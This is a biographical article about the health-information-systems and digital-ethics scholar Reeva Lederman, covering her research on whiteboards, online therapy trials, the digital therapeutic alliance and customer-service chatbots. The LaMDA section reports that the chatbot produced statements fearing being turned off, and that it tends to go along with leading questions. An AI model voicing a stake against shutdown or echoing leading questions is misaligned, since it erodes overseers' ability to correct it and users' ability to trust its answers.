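# Reeva Lederman, scholar of health information systems and digital ethics

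## Education, career and early research on hospital information (2000–2012)

Reeva Lederman is a professor at the University of Melbourne, where she works in the School of Computing and Information Systems. Most of her research is on health care, particularly how patients and clinicians use paper and computer systems that carry information about illness and treatment. In recent years she has also written about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI).

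Lederman works in information systems, the academic study of how people and organisations use technology to handle information. Researchers in this field are more likely than computer scientists to ask how nurses use a hospital's scheduling program, and why they still keep a whiteboard next to the terminal. Such questions lead fairly easily to ethics. Lederman was co-writing papers on privacy and customer data by 2002. AI came into her work through mental health care, and the University of Melbourne's profile *Prof Reeva Lederman* lists a 2018 grant for using AI and smartphone sensors to personalise online therapy. By 2020 she was leading her school's digital ethics group.

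### Degrees, posts and awards

Lederman holds a graduate diploma from Monash University, a postgraduate diploma from Swinburne University of Technology, and a research master's degree and a PhD from the University of Melbourne. She joined the Melbourne faculty in 2000, according to the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *Annual Report 2020*, and completed her PhD in 2008. Her staff page, with text from 2015, lists her as Senior Lecturer, and the Centre's 2020 report lists her as Professor, so she became a professor between those years.

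She won a Staff Equity Research Fellowship in 2006. The engineering faculty gave her its 2014 teaching award for work on how students can help make teaching materials that others then reuse. Her main research prize is the 2012 Stafford Beer Medal, which she shared with Robert Johnston, a colleague in her department. The OR Society, a British professional body for operational research (the use of analysis and mathematics to improve how organisations run), gives the medal for the year's most outstanding contribution to information systems or knowledge management in its journals. The society's *Inside OR* (2013) names them as the 2012 recipients for a 2011 paper. Under the society's rules, only papers from the preceding year's volume can win.

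### Why manual systems persist

The prize-winning paper came at the end of about eight years' work on "the persistence of manual systems in the face of technological change", which Lederman describes as a particular interest. Air traffic controllers kept rearranging strips of paper long after computers could track aircraft. Ambulance dispatchers sorted tickets in a metal box, and hospital wards used magnets and marker pens. Lederman looked for the explanation in the work itself rather than in staff being slow to change. Her doctoral thesis drew on psychology to explain how people engage with such tangible artefacts.

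In *The Significance of Routines for the Analysis and Design of Information Systems*, Lederman, Johnston and Milton (2003) start from two competing theories of how people act. In the deliberative theory, which they take from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, a person builds a model of the world, reasons from it to a plan, and then carries out the plan. Manufacturing Resource Planning, a type of factory software, follows this theory almost literally. The computer holds a schedule of what the company wants to make and databases of the parts in each product and the stock on hand. From these it deduces what to buy and what to assemble, and operators receive the resulting schedule.

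The rival theory is situated action, which the three researchers draw from the work of Lucy Suchman and Philip Agre. In this theory, people respond more or less directly to the situation in front of them, and they succeed partly because their surroundings have a helpful structure. Shoshana Zuboff's study of a paper mill gives an example. Workers there had controlled a boiler by its feel and heat. When the job moved to a computer screen, they lost the cues their skill depended on and could no longer regulate the temperature accurately. They complained of having to watch the boiler overflow.

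Lederman and her colleagues added a case of their own, a factory where four people made about 200 air compressors a year. When a customer phoned, the person taking the call wrote a line on a whiteboard with the client's name and any options, such as colour or motor size. That person could see all the stock from the phone, and so knew whether any non-standard parts needed ordering. The assembler started with a machine base and consulted the board only for the order's non-standard details, because the shape of the parts guided his use of the tools and he knew the rest. When the job was done, its line came off the board. The factory managed without a parts list or inventory system because the shelves were in view. The study was small, and the researchers called it preliminary. A factory with thousands of parts in three warehouses could not check its stock this way.

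Such arrangements do not easily fit textbook definitions of an information system, which require data, processing, output and feedback. A box of tickets, for example, has no obvious data file. In their 2007 chapter *Are Routine Manual Systems Genuine Information Systems?*, Lederman and Johnston offer a wider test with four parts: facts, a transformation of those facts, a signal that results from the transformation, and action by a person in response. In an ambulance control room, the position of a ticket in the dispatcher's box is a fact. A ticket facing forward means that the vehicle is out on a call. Turning it round is the transformation, and the reversed ticket is a signal that the crew is heading back and free for another job. The allocator responds by sending them out again. A steam engine's governor, which opens and closes a valve as the engine slows and speeds up, fails the test because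 it works without anyone reading a signal.

The test does what they wanted, but it may be too broad. They count a huddle of controllers talking intently as a signal because a colleague who sees it knows there is trouble, and by that standard much of ordinary office life would also count as an information system.

### Decision support and situated choice

In *Decision support or support for situated choice*, Lederman and Johnston (2011) used this work to criticize how designers approach such systems. Researchers who wanted to understand or replace manual systems had often treated them as decision support systems. For Lederman and Johnston, a decision support system gives people a model of their situation so that they can reason about what would follow from each possible action. They argued that effective manual systems work differently, and proposed calling them "situated choice support systems".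 In such a system, the arrangement of the workplace limits what a person can do next, and visible cues then prompt a quick choice among the few remaining options.

Their evidence was a detailed case study of a whiteboard that staff used to allocate beds in the intensive care unit of a large general hospital. The 2007 chapter appears to describe the same board. The unit had 24 beds, 20 for intensive care and four for high dependency patients. The board showed a plan of the ward, with a large rectangle for the nurses' station and 24 smaller ones around it in the positions of the real cubicles. It hung in full view of the beds, where several people could read it at once.

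Suppose a heart patient is in bed 21. The patient's name is on a magnetic card in rectangle 21 of the board, written in the blue marker used for cardiac patients; all other names are in black. When it looks as though the patient could leave intensive care, someone adds an orange magnet for a possible discharge. Two orange magnets mean "maybe, maybe". Once the discharge is definite, staff add a green magnet. Meanwhile, the hospital is sending up a new patient, whose name card waits at the side of the board with a red magnet. When staff allocate bed 21 to the new patient, they can place that card half on and half off the rectangle to show that the patient has not yet moved in.

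Staff in different roles use the same board differently. The physiotherapist who treats heart and chest patients gets the day's list from the blue names. A managing nurse who sees a lot of green starts looking for beds in the general wards. Yellow magnets mark patients who will receive no further treatment, and when there are many, the chaplain prepares for families who need support. Each of them has learned what to do in response to a colour and does it without weighing alternatives. For this reason, Lederman and Johnston (2008) objected to calling such work "decision making" in *Manual collaboration systems*, an earlier version of the argument. They reasoned that choosing is the defining feature of a decision, and that the board's design reduces the need to evaluate choices.

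Their own description raises a difficulty for this view. In the 2007 chapter they also report that staff gathered round the board, and could solve problems and rework discharge scenarios more easily because the magnets were easy to swap. Moving magnets to see how a scenario would turn out looks very much like reasoning about consequences with the help of a model, which is what they take decision support to be for. In 2008 they claimed only that *much* of the activity was reactive and routine, but by 2011 they held that the board's support "cannot be validly conceived as decision support". The milder claim fits the description better. The board seems to serve both kinds of work, though quick responses to cues make up the larger part.

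One well-described ward is enough to refute the assumption that whatever helps people choose an action must be decision support. It can also show in detail how the alternative works, though not how common such systems are. For the ambulance tickets and flight strips, Lederman and Johnston relied on fieldwork by other researchers, who were asking different questions. Their cases were also limited to manual systems that had lasted, because a study of why such systems persist leaves out those that staff have abandoned. Showing that a whiteboard serves patients better than software would require a comparison with similar wards that had gone digital.

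The advice to designers, however, holds whether or not the whiteboard is better. In 2003 Lederman and colleagues had already concluded that a system for routine work needs to record only what the routine leaves out, as the compressor factory did with its colours and motor sizes. They also wanted designers to think about how technology could structure a workplace, and to take seriously information that is useful only for a moment. The orange magnet's "maybe, maybe", for example, prompts nurses to begin thinking about the next patient, but a database with a yes-or-no field for discharge could not record it. Lederman and Johnston warned in 2011 against applying the decision support model uncritically to skilled routine work. They said their alternative could potentially inform new designs, so it was still an untested theory of design. Others in the Melbourne department were trying to build a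 full method on the same foundations, and Lederman co-authored a 2005 conference paper on it. Waller, Johnston and Milton, in *An Action-Centred Approach to Conceptualising Information Support for Routine Work*, present that method as a radical alternative to conventional analysis and design.

### Prescribing errors and patient privacy

Alongside her whiteboard research, which looked at systems that worked, Lederman studied hospital systems that failed. One of her first papers, from 2002, examined how poor information systems lengthen hospital queues. In *Exploring errors in a medication process*, Lederman and Parkes (2002) used the psychologist James Reason's model of organisational accidents to ask whether information failures contribute to prescribing mistakes. In Reason's model, the person who makes the final slip is seldom the whole cause, because managers and designers have usually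 built weaknesses into the system long before.

Other researchers had already applied the model to medicine. Lederman and Parkes connected it to information systems and wanted to use it for prediction. Investigators usually use a model of this kind after an accident, to trace the causes. Used in advance, it can help identify conditions in which errors are likely, such as a doctor having to prescribe without information held elsewhere in the hospital, so that someone can repair the system before a patient is harmed. In *Systems failure in hospitals*, Lederman and Parkes (2005) pursued the idea in the HIV ward of a large public hospital and concluded that poor information systems may contribute to prescribing errors. Their caution was appropriate, because a study of a single ward can reveal weak points in the flow of information but cannot establish what share of errors they cause. Testing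 the model's predictions would also require a count of later errors, to see whether they occurred where the model had placed them.

Alongside this research, Lederman studied privacy from 2002 to 2005, beginning with businesses. With Martin Gibbs, Graeme Shanks and Rajiv De Silva, she examined how privacy relates to the quality of firms' customer data. She, Shanks and Gibbs wrote in 2003 about what privacy obligations mean for information systems developers, and in 2005 about data quality, privacy and the fragmentation of databases. She was the sole author of the two papers that addressed these questions in hospitals. In 2004 she wrote about what data privacy legislation implies for developing hospital systems, and in the title of a 2005 paper she asked whether large hospitals can "really protect patient data".

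Fragmented records make patients' privacy harder to protect. If admissions, pathology and the pharmacy each keep their own record of a patient, someone must find every copy before the patient can see everything the hospital holds or have a mistake fully corrected. Correcting one database leaves the error in the other two, and each copy needs its own access controls. A hospital could intend to obey the law and still be unable to, because no one there knows where all the data are. The problem comes from system design as much as from staff conduct, and Lederman and Parkes had approached prescribing errors in the same way.

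On her 2015 page, Lederman left out most of her conference papers from before 2004 but kept two on privacy, explaining that it was "still a special interest of mine".

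## Online health forums and therapy for young people (2010–2026)

Lederman's privacy research concerned hospitals' records about patients, but by 2010 many patients were also publishing details of their illnesses in online health forums. Readers of a forum seldom know who is advising them, or whether that person's illness resembles their own. With Fan, Smith and Chang, Lederman studied how readers decide whom to believe. She lists a conference paper on the subject from 2010, a 2013 paper that combined qualitative and quantitative methods, and two journal articles from 2014. *Who can you trust?* is about how forum users assess credibility, while *How Trust Is Formed in Online Health Communities* treats trust as a process. In an article for Pursuit, the university's magazine, she asked why people take health advice more readily from "e-strangers" than from strangers in the street.

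Over the same years she helped build Moderated Online Social Therapy (MOST), an online community whose members had better grounds for trust because a clinic admitted them and professionals read their posts. Its first users were young people recovering from a first episode of psychosis, an illness that can involve hallucinations and delusions. Her main partners were Mario Alvarez-Jimenez of Orygen, a youth mental health centre in Melbourne; the psychologist John Gleeson; and the computing researcher Greg Wadley.

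### How MOST works

Psychosis usually begins in adolescence or early adulthood and interrupts school, first jobs and friendships. Specialist services typically treat young people for about two years, then transfer them to general care. Symptoms have often eased by then, but work and social life recover more slowly, and the risk of relapse stays high. Gleeson, Alvarez-Jimenez and Lederman (2012), in *Moderated Online Social Therapy for Recovery From Early Psychosis*, described keeping patients in treatment and maintaining their early gains as a major challenge. Extending specialist care is expensive, but an online service could continue for longer at lower intensity.

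People tended to stop using online therapy, and Lederman, Wadley and colleagues (2014) addressed this problem in *Moderated online social therapy*. They studied patients with first-episode psychosis, reviewed theories about existing online services, and drew up design goals. The theories included supportive accountability, which holds that people persist with an online program when they feel answerable to someone they trust, and positive psychology, which works with people's strengths as well as their symptoms. Their system, MOST, therefore put therapy, a social network and clinicians on a single site. The network gave users a reason to return, and the clinicians could encourage them while keeping the site safe.

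*The Horyzons project* (Alvarez-Jimenez, Koval and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the parts of HORYZONS, the version of MOST for first-episode psychosis. Its therapy content comes in short interactive "steps", grouped into "pathways" on themes such as spotting the early signs of a relapse, managing anxiety or finding work. A step may include a comic of 20 to 24 panels, or a card game for identifying personal strengths. It also suggests something to do away from the screen. A step about job hunting, for example, might suggest dropping off a CV at ten organisations.

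MOST's social network is called the café. Peer workers, young people who have themselves experienced mental illness, start discussions there and show others how to use it. A function called "Talk it out" lets users put a problem to the group, such as whether to mention mental illness in a job interview. The group works through suggestions and their pros and cons with a moderator, and the site saves the solution for later users. Each participant also has a clinician, who phones at the start, agrees with them on how often they will log in, and sends weekly suggestions. A vocational worker helps those who want a job or a course.

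### The HORYZONS pilot

In *On the HORYZON*, Alvarez-Jimenez, Bendall and colleagues (2013) reported a one-month pilot with 20 participants, none of whom dropped out. Nineteen used the social network, 14 used the system for at least three weeks, and 12 completed three or more therapy modules. Depressive symptoms fell significantly, but all the participants were also receiving their usual treatment and there was no control group, so the site may not have been the cause. The 2014 design paper describes a six-week trial with young patients, which may be the same study.

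Safety was the harder problem. A social network could make a suspicious person more suspicious, or expose a vulnerable one to hostility. The team gave moderators a separate interface where they could follow all activity, suspend accounts or shut down the site. Software checked posts against a dictionary of words connected with self-harm. Users could report a post, or hide their profile and everything they had written.

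The team decided in advance what would count as safe. Every participant had to report feeling supported by the moderators, no more than two could have a psychotic relapse, and there could be no deliberate self-harm or unlawful entry to the system. The pilot met all of these conditions. One participant went into hospital after a relapse, which the treating team believed was unrelated to HORYZONS.

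When interviewers asked why the site felt safe, participants mentioned its closed membership, the moderators, their partial anonymity and the clinic behind it. Of these, readers of a public forum often have only the anonymity. With 20 participants over one month, the study was too small and short to detect rare or slow harms, and the researchers' close links to the clinic may have led participants to speak more favourably in interviews.

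### The randomised trial

Between October 2013 and January 2017, Alvarez-Jimenez and colleagues recruited 170 people aged 16 to 27 who were in remission and about to leave the specialist service. For safety, they excluded anyone with more than a moderate risk of suicide. They randomly assigned 86 people to HORYZONS plus usual care for 18 months, and 84 to usual care alone. Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors did not.

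The primary outcome of the HORYZONS trial was social functioning, which interviewers rated on the Personal and Social Performance Scale. Both groups began and ended at about 67 points. HORYZONS had no detectable effect on this outcome, as the difference between the groups' changes was −0.29 points (95% confidence interval −4.20 to 3.63).

The researchers had expected the usual-care group to decline after leaving the specialist service, but it did not. They point out that their participants started with higher functioning than those in similar trials, and that both groups had access to good youth mental health services. Either would have left HORYZONS less room to help. They also accept that HORYZONS may not be effective enough at improving social functioning.

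Two of the 13 secondary outcomes favoured HORYZONS at 18 months. The table shows these two outcomes and the figures for hospital admissions.

| Outcome | HORYZONS plus usual care | Usual care alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work or education, at start and at 18 months | 62%, then 78% | 74%, then 70% | 0.04 |
| Visited emergency services | 19% | 39% | 0.03 |
| Admitted to hospital for psychosis | 13% | 27% | 0.07 |
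| Admitted to hospital for any mental health problem | 22% | 31% | 0.15 |

The researchers call the result for work and education a key finding. They estimate that the odds of being in work or education rose 5.5 times as much in the HORYZONS group as in the other group. The confidence interval runs from 1.09 to 28.23, so the effect could be almost zero or very large. The HORYZONS group also started 12 percentage points behind the other group and finished eight points ahead, and some of that change may be a low starting figure returning towards the average. The criterion was also fairly easy to meet, since a week in a minimum-wage job counted.

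If the estimate is right, HORYZONS keeps one in every five people who receive it from needing emergency care, which would matter a great deal to a health service. Judging by the percentages, however, fewer than 110 of the 170 participants supplied data on this outcome. With 13 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would be unsurprising, and neither favourable result would survive a standard correction for the number of tests. Both results are good reasons for another trial. The researchers overstate the finding on hospital admissions for psychosis. They call the difference a non-significant trend in the abstract but count it among the benefits of HORYZONS in the conclusion.

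The other nine secondary outcomes, including depression, self-esteem and quality of life, showed no difference at 18 months. Negative symptoms, such as withdrawal and lack of motivation, improved more with HORYZONS during the first year, but the advantage had gone by the end. The lack of any effect on loneliness or social support is the most awkward result for a therapy built around a social network. Some users found company there, but social anxiety, paranoia or confusion about how the network worked kept others out.

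The design did better at its original aim of keeping people involved. Online therapies typically last about ten weeks, but 80% of the HORYZONS group logged in over at least three months and 47% over at least nine. Participants logged in a median of 24 times, but one logged in 1,529 times. The heaviest users made the largest gains in work and education, and Orygen's *Online therapy boosts long-term recovery for young people experiencing first episode psychosis* (2022) reports better prospects for those who used the platform consistently. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trial itself, because people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep logging in.

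The author lists suggest that Lederman contributed more to the platform than to the clinical research. She is first of five authors on the 2014 design paper, third of ten on the pilot and fifteenth of 24 on the trial. On the trial paper, she is the only author affiliated solely with a computing school. She wrote a 2012 conference paper on MOST with Wadley, Alvarez-Jimenez and Gleeson, and records her contribution as 40%.

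### Phone sensors and the Momentum trial

In HORYZONS a clinician chose each user's weekly suggestions, which limited how many people the service could take. Lederman's 2018 grant funded work on the same task, using AI and smartphone sensors to personalise online therapy. D'Alfonso, Lederman and colleagues give an example of how such a system could work in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction* (2020). Someone who normally goes to bed before midnight is on social media at 3 a.m. for the third weeknight in a row. Together with other signs, such as a change in typing, this might indicate insomnia caused by stress, and the app could immediately offer an exercise.

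They want the app to explain why it made the suggestion, since users are more likely to trust advice when they know the reason for it. They also see a conflict with the user's autonomy, because an app that chooses well saves effort but also narrows what the user sees and can steer them in a direction they did not choose. Lederman discussed the ethics of online therapy in a separate paper the same year.

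The team also adapted MOST for other groups. *Moderated online social therapy for depression relapse prevention in young people* (Rice, Gleeson and colleagues, including Lederman and Wadley, 2018) reports a pilot of a version for youth depression. Another 2018 grant funded a trial for young people at ultra-high risk of psychosis, meaning those with warning signs who have not had a full episode. *Enhancing social functioning and long-term recovery in young people* (Alvarez-Jimenez, Gleeson and colleagues, 2018) explains that this group needs more than prevention because they tend to struggle at work and socially whether or not they develop psychosis.

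In 2025, Lederman and her co-authors published the trial protocol for Momentum, the therapy for this group. They compare usual treatment with and without Momentum to test whether it improves social functioning and symptoms that occur across several diagnoses. HORYZONS made no difference to social functioning, but participants who start with poorer functioning would have more room to improve. The University of Melbourne's profile of Lederman highlights the protocol and lists no results.

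### The digital therapeutic alliance

The therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between therapist and client. The psychologist Edward Bordin divided it into agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks to achieve them, and a bond of trust. Its quality is one of the better-established influences on whether therapy succeeds. The digital therapeutic alliance is the equivalent relationship, if one exists, between a user and a mental health app.

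Lederman, Gleeson and colleagues adapted MOST for people looking after a young person with a mental illness (*Support for Carers of Young People with Mental Illness*, 2019). In Open Forum's *Smartphone therapy?*, the team reported that carers seemed to form an alliance with the system itself by developing shared goals, and that they responded to its automated, personal feedback. Therapists also moderated the carers' version, so it is hard to separate attachment to the software from attachment to the therapists.

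Melbourne hosted the first symposium on the digital therapeutic alliance in 2019, according to *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (2025). Lederman and D'Alfonso then edited a journal issue on the subject. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (2021), they apply the term to everything from therapy by video call to AI therapists, and ask whether developers should imitate face-to-face therapy at all. A literature review in the same issue found that clients were generally satisfied with the alliance they formed over video, while therapists worried about its quality.

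In their 2020 paper, D'Alfonso and colleagues focused on apps. Most early questionnaires for apps were therapy questionnaires with "therapist" replaced by "app". The most careful one was the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure, 25 statements that Katherine Berry, Sandra Bucci and others had developed with clients and mental health staff. Berry and Bucci, both at the University of Manchester, joined D'Alfonso and Lederman in reviewing the measure item by item, using research on how people interact with computers.

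Several of the measure's items changed meaning when an app took the therapist's place. People may tell an app things they are ashamed of because no one is listening, whereas in therapy such openness is a sign of trust in the listener. The statement "The more I use the app, the more I get out of it" had replaced one about therapist and client being willing to work hard. But moderate use may be enough, and for some people more could be harmful. The measure's developers had also dropped a statement about whether the app feels persuasive, although there is a field of research on designing persuasive technology.

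One objection is that an alliance needs two parties, and software, unlike a therapist, cannot care about a client or sincerely agree to a goal. A commentator for The Mental Elf, a mental health research blog, had only ever thought of the alliance as a relationship between humans, in which the client feels listened to and understood.

D'Alfonso and colleagues concede that a smartphone has no intentions and that its signals of empathy do not come from any consciousness. They also doubt that a device can accept a user in the sense the original questionnaire intended. But they argue that users may still respond to it as a social partner. In the 1960s people attributed human qualities to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later research found that people often apply social rules to computers. An app that visibly adapts to its user's mood could therefore give a sense of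 empathy by simulating it. To assess the app's part in the relationship, they suggest judging whether its designers built it to fulfil the responsibilities it ought to have.

This works as long as the "alliance" is something the user experiences. Feeling supported can keep someone using an app whether or not anything returns the feeling, and a questionnaire can measure it. But D'Alfonso and colleagues cite evidence that people's friendliness towards computers is largely automatic, and they question what an item about feeling friendly towards an app would measure. Their answer is also weaker for goals than for bonds, because agreement about goals requires the app to adjust to what the user wants, while a user can feel warmth towards an app on their own. CORC's *Is it possible to form a digital therapeutic alliance* reports that a lack of agreement on goals was one of five themes in a 2023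 qualitative study by Tong, Lederman and colleagues of the alliance with fully automated apps.

That study led to a new questionnaire. *Digital therapeutic alliance in the context of unguided mental health apps* gives its five dimensions as flexibility, self-initiative, emotional experiences, openness and goals. In *Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)*, Tong, Lederman and colleagues (2025) wrote the items, then checked that they covered the concept and appeared to measure it. They piloted the scale in a one-off survey of 542 people about mindfulness apps and a 30-day study of 58 people using an evidence-based mental health app. They found that the final 39-item version was reliable and that its scores agreed with those on related measures.

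They also explored whether scores predict later results (predictive validity), but did not include this among the scale's demonstrated strengths. Predictive validity is the most important property for clinical purposes. An earlier review by Tong, Lederman and colleagues, *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps* (2022), found only two studies that compared alliance with clinical outcomes in such apps. One, of meditation apps, found that people who reported a stronger alliance in the third or fourth week had slightly larger reductions in distress. The other found no significant correlation. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* (2025), by other researchers, still called the link unclear and named imprecise measurement as a possible reason. A better questionnaire could help settle whether alliance predicts outcomes,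 but only in larger studies that measure alliance early and follow users long enough to see who recovers.

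## Digital ethics, CAIDE and chatbots (2020–2026)

While working with D'Alfonso on what an alliance with an app could be, Lederman also took on responsibility for digital ethics at the University of Melbourne. Digital ethics is the study of right and wrong in the design and use of digital technology, including AI. Much of her work in the field concerns what an organisation owes to people who bring their troubles to its software, a practical question that had already come up in online therapy.

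### The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

The university launched the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) in March 2020. It brought together researchers from law, engineering, science and arts, and its stated purpose was to promote fair, transparent and accountable use of AI and other digital technology. The first co-directors were Jeannie Paterson, a scholar of consumer law, and Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems can explain their decisions. In its first year CAIDE taught AI, ethics and law to 168 undergraduates and made submissions to three government inquiries. Its researchers published 11 peer-reviewed papers, on subjects including COVID-19 tracing and violence against animals in video games.

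In 2020, according to the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), Lederman led the digital ethics group in her school and sat on CAIDE's five-member steering committee, which helped the co-directors develop a research agenda. She also supervised the three senior research fellows in digital ethics: Simon Coghlan, a moral philosopher and veterinarian; Marc Cheong, a data scientist who did early research on Twitter and also works on philosophy; and Kobi Leins, who wrote her doctorate on whether the law of armed conflict restricts weapons that use nanotechnology.

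Two of the fellows, Coghlan and Cheong, took lecturing posts in Lederman's school when their contracts ended in late 2021, according to the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *CAIDE End of Year Report* (2021). By the end of 2024 they were CAIDE's deputy directors. Coghlan co-wrote most of Lederman's work on digital ethics, so her ideas are often hard to separate from his.

Lederman's formal role at the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) seems to have ended. The page for a project that began in 2021 still describes her as a member of the steering committee. By June 2026, CAIDE's *People* page listed two of her former colleagues on the committee as members of an advisory board, but it did not list Lederman. Her university profile from the same month gives her post as professor and mentions no role at CAIDE. Neither page dates the change.

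### Four principles for online therapy

In *Ethical Issues in Online Mental Health Interventions* (June 2020), Lederman, D'Alfonso and colleagues asked how an online service can meet the ethical requirements of ordinary psychological practice, and what new questions it raises. Demand for youth mental health care was putting pressure on clinics, and some companies were selling online therapies with no evidence that they worked. The six authors, who included Coghlan and several of the people who had built MOST, discussed how they had responded to ethical problems in designing their own therapies. They described their contribution as sorting the known problems of online mental health care under an established framework. D'Alfonso and others on the team had already written about MOST's ethics in a 2019 article, also called *Moderated online social therapy*.

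The framework comes from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who published it in 1979. It has four principles:

- Autonomy: respect people's informed choices about their own lives.
- Beneficence: act for their good.
- Non-maleficence: avoid harming them.
- Justice: share benefits and burdens fairly.

Clinicians and hospital ethics committees have used these principles for decades. This is a good practical reason to choose them, because even a psychiatrist who has never thought about software can ask whether an app respects autonomy.

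HORYZONS is a useful example of what the principles require. Beneficence requires evidence that a therapy helps, and the HORYZONS trial produced only a little. A company that has run no trial lacks even that. Justice is a reason to offer therapy online, because a website can reach people who live far from a clinic or cannot get an appointment. But the trial excluded people at higher risk of suicide. This was a sensible way to avoid harm, though it kept out some of those who most needed help.

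The hardest problem for HORYZONS was how to handle posts that hint at self-harm. A therapist in a consulting room can respond to such a remark at once, but a social network user may post it in the middle of the night, and the first people to read it may be other vulnerable young people. To deal with this, the designers combined word-matching software with user reports and moderators.

These measures reduce the risk of harm but somewhat limit users' autonomy, because users know that staff can read everything they write. The option to hide their posts gives them back some control. A dictionary of self-harm words would flag harmless posts, such as a song lyric about death, and miss worrying ones, such as "you won't have to worry about me next week". Unless the service makes clear when moderators are on duty, a user may assume that someone is always reading.

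The four principles help designers identify such conflicts but do not settle them, because Beauchamp and Childress did not rank the principles. A designer still has to judge how much monitoring a given reduction in risk is worth. The framework also grew out of medicine, which centres on the relationship between a professional and a patient, whereas an online service adds other users, a software supplier and sometimes an automated adviser. Some writers on automated therapy therefore add a fifth principle, explicability, which requires that people can find out how a system reached its advice and who is responsible for it. D'Alfonso and Lederman's proposal that an app should explain its suggestions would fit under this principle, though it could also be defended on grounds of autonomy.

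### Customer service chatbots

In 2021 Lederman joined Paterson, Coghlan and Yvette Maker, CAIDE's research manager, in a project on the chatbots that Australian telecommunications companies use to handle questions and complaints. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet customers, gave them $54,003. That was almost half of the money ACCAN awarded in its 2021 round, judging by the Department of Infrastructure's *Funding of telecommunications consumer representation grants* (2022). The government funds ACCAN and recovers the cost through a licence charge on telecommunications carriers, so the industry indirectly paid for the research.

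The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *Questioning the Chatbot* page sets out the case for and against the technology. A company can answer more customers at lower cost, and customers may wait less and get help at any hour. The researchers wanted to investigate five risks:

- Customers may misunderstand what the bot is, for example by taking it for a person.
- Some people may find it hard or impossible to use.
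- The service may be poor.
- Personal information may leak.
- Criminals may build a lookalike bot to collect passwords or bank details.

They also planned to recommend ways of dealing with these risks. ACCAN described the aim slightly differently, as finding strategies to help *consumers* navigate them. The difference matters because even a careful customer who has learned to spot a fake bot cannot reach a human unless the company provides a way to do so.

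The University of Melbourne lists *Questioning the Chatbot* as completed, with funding from 2021 to 2022. Its entry, like the CAIDE and ACCAN pages, includes no method, findings or recommendations. The list of risks is therefore best read as the researchers' starting point rather than as evidence of how often these harms occur.

Lederman later discussed the subject with the news agency AAP. Wark's article, *AI chatbots pushing buttons of weary telco customers*, covered new figures from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the industry regulator. Customers had taken 7.1% of complaints to the industry ombudsman, up from 6.9% in the previous quarter and the third quarterly rise in a row. Lederman said that complaints are more likely when customers cannot transfer their inquiry to a human. She said that chatbots become repetitive and people feel trapped in a loop in which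 nobody will ever answer their question.

The complaint figures count complaints that a company and its customer could not resolve, whether or not a chatbot was involved, so they do not show that chatbots were to blame. The latest rise was also only 0.2 percentage points. The ombudsman had recorded a 71.9% increase in issues involving financial hardship in a year, which could have pushed up disputes by itself. Surveys do support the broader point that customers are unhappy. University of Queensland (2026) researchers cite a survey of 1,031 Australians in which 78% had used automated customer service but only 39% were satisfied with it. Testing Lederman's more specific claim would require comparing similar customers with and without a button for reaching a person.

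Her other comment to AAP concerned a rarer and more serious problem. "A real danger is that a person might disclose a threat", she said, and believe that someone real was on the line and might take it further. A phone company is a likely place for this to happen. In the same round of grants, ACCAN funded a study of family phone plans and the surveillance risks they create for victims of domestic violence. A woman might ask a chatbot how to leave a shared plan because her former partner is using it to follow her. If the bot expresses sympathy and then offers a menu of plans, she may think she has told a real person who might act on it.

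HORYZONS had moderators who could act on such a message. A company's chatbot may have no one monitoring it, and making it more lifelike can increase the danger. The tendency to treat software as a social partner, which Lederman and D'Alfonso hoped to use for therapy, then encourages people to rely on help that will not come. A notice that says "you are talking to a bot" would correct the false belief that a person is replying, but it would not get the threat to anyone who could act on it. The company also needs software that can recognise such messages and a person to receive them.

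Regulators have begun to ask for some of this. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority said that organisations using chatbots must always offer the option to speak to a representative (Malay Mail, 2025). It also said that firms must make sure customers know they are dealing with a chatbot, and that the chatbot must not give evasive or incorrect answers. In Australia, ACMA (2026) found that AI adoption by phone companies and other industries was prompting calls for stronger governance, transparency and safeguards.

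Lederman has continued to study what people reveal and to whom. Her University of Melbourne profile lists a 2021 research contract on how users perceive and accept an "intelligent virtual interviewer", and a 2025 systematic review of research on disclosing private information.

### LaMDA and the risks of AI

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to have feelings. He released a conversation in which LaMDA produced statements about a deep fear of being turned off, comparing it to death. Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. A spokeswoman quoted in The Conversation said that LaMDA tends to go along with leading questions.

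Lederman responded in an article called "Is sentience really the debate to have?" Its main point, according to the summary on her Pursuit page, is that there are bigger questions about AI's overall lack of transparency. Pursuit also lists the article under Carmelina Contarino, a CAIDE research associate who had been an intern there in 2021.

There is a good case for putting transparency first. Lemoine's evidence was a transcript, and a system trained on a vast amount of human writing could produce moving sentences about death whether or not it felt anything. To assess his claim further, outsiders would have needed to know how Google had trained LaMDA and what happened inside it when it answered. Transparency also matters where nobody suspects sentience, as when a bank uses software to reject a loan application. But it would not have settled whether LaMDA was sentient, because researchers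 have no agreed test for sentience. Someone who thinks machines might suffer could accept the case for transparency and still want the debate that the article's title puts in doubt.

In the Cosmos article *Is Google's AI chatbot LaMDA sentient?*, Cheong similarly warned against projecting human emotions onto machines. Lederman later addressed animal sentience as an ethical issue in a 2026 paper on AI ethics guidelines.

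She does not appear to have taken a public position on the largest claims about AI risk. None of the publications highlighted on her university profile is about AI causing a catastrophe, or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. She has also said little about particular laws. The 2020 ethics paper expressed a hope of informing future regulation. CAIDE was active in regulation, and a government discussion paper on privacy law cited its 2021 submission 37 times, but Lederman is not among the people CAIDE's 2021 report names as behind its four submissions that year. Her chatbot work is concerned with harm that ordinary systems can already do to their users.

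### Teaching digital ethics

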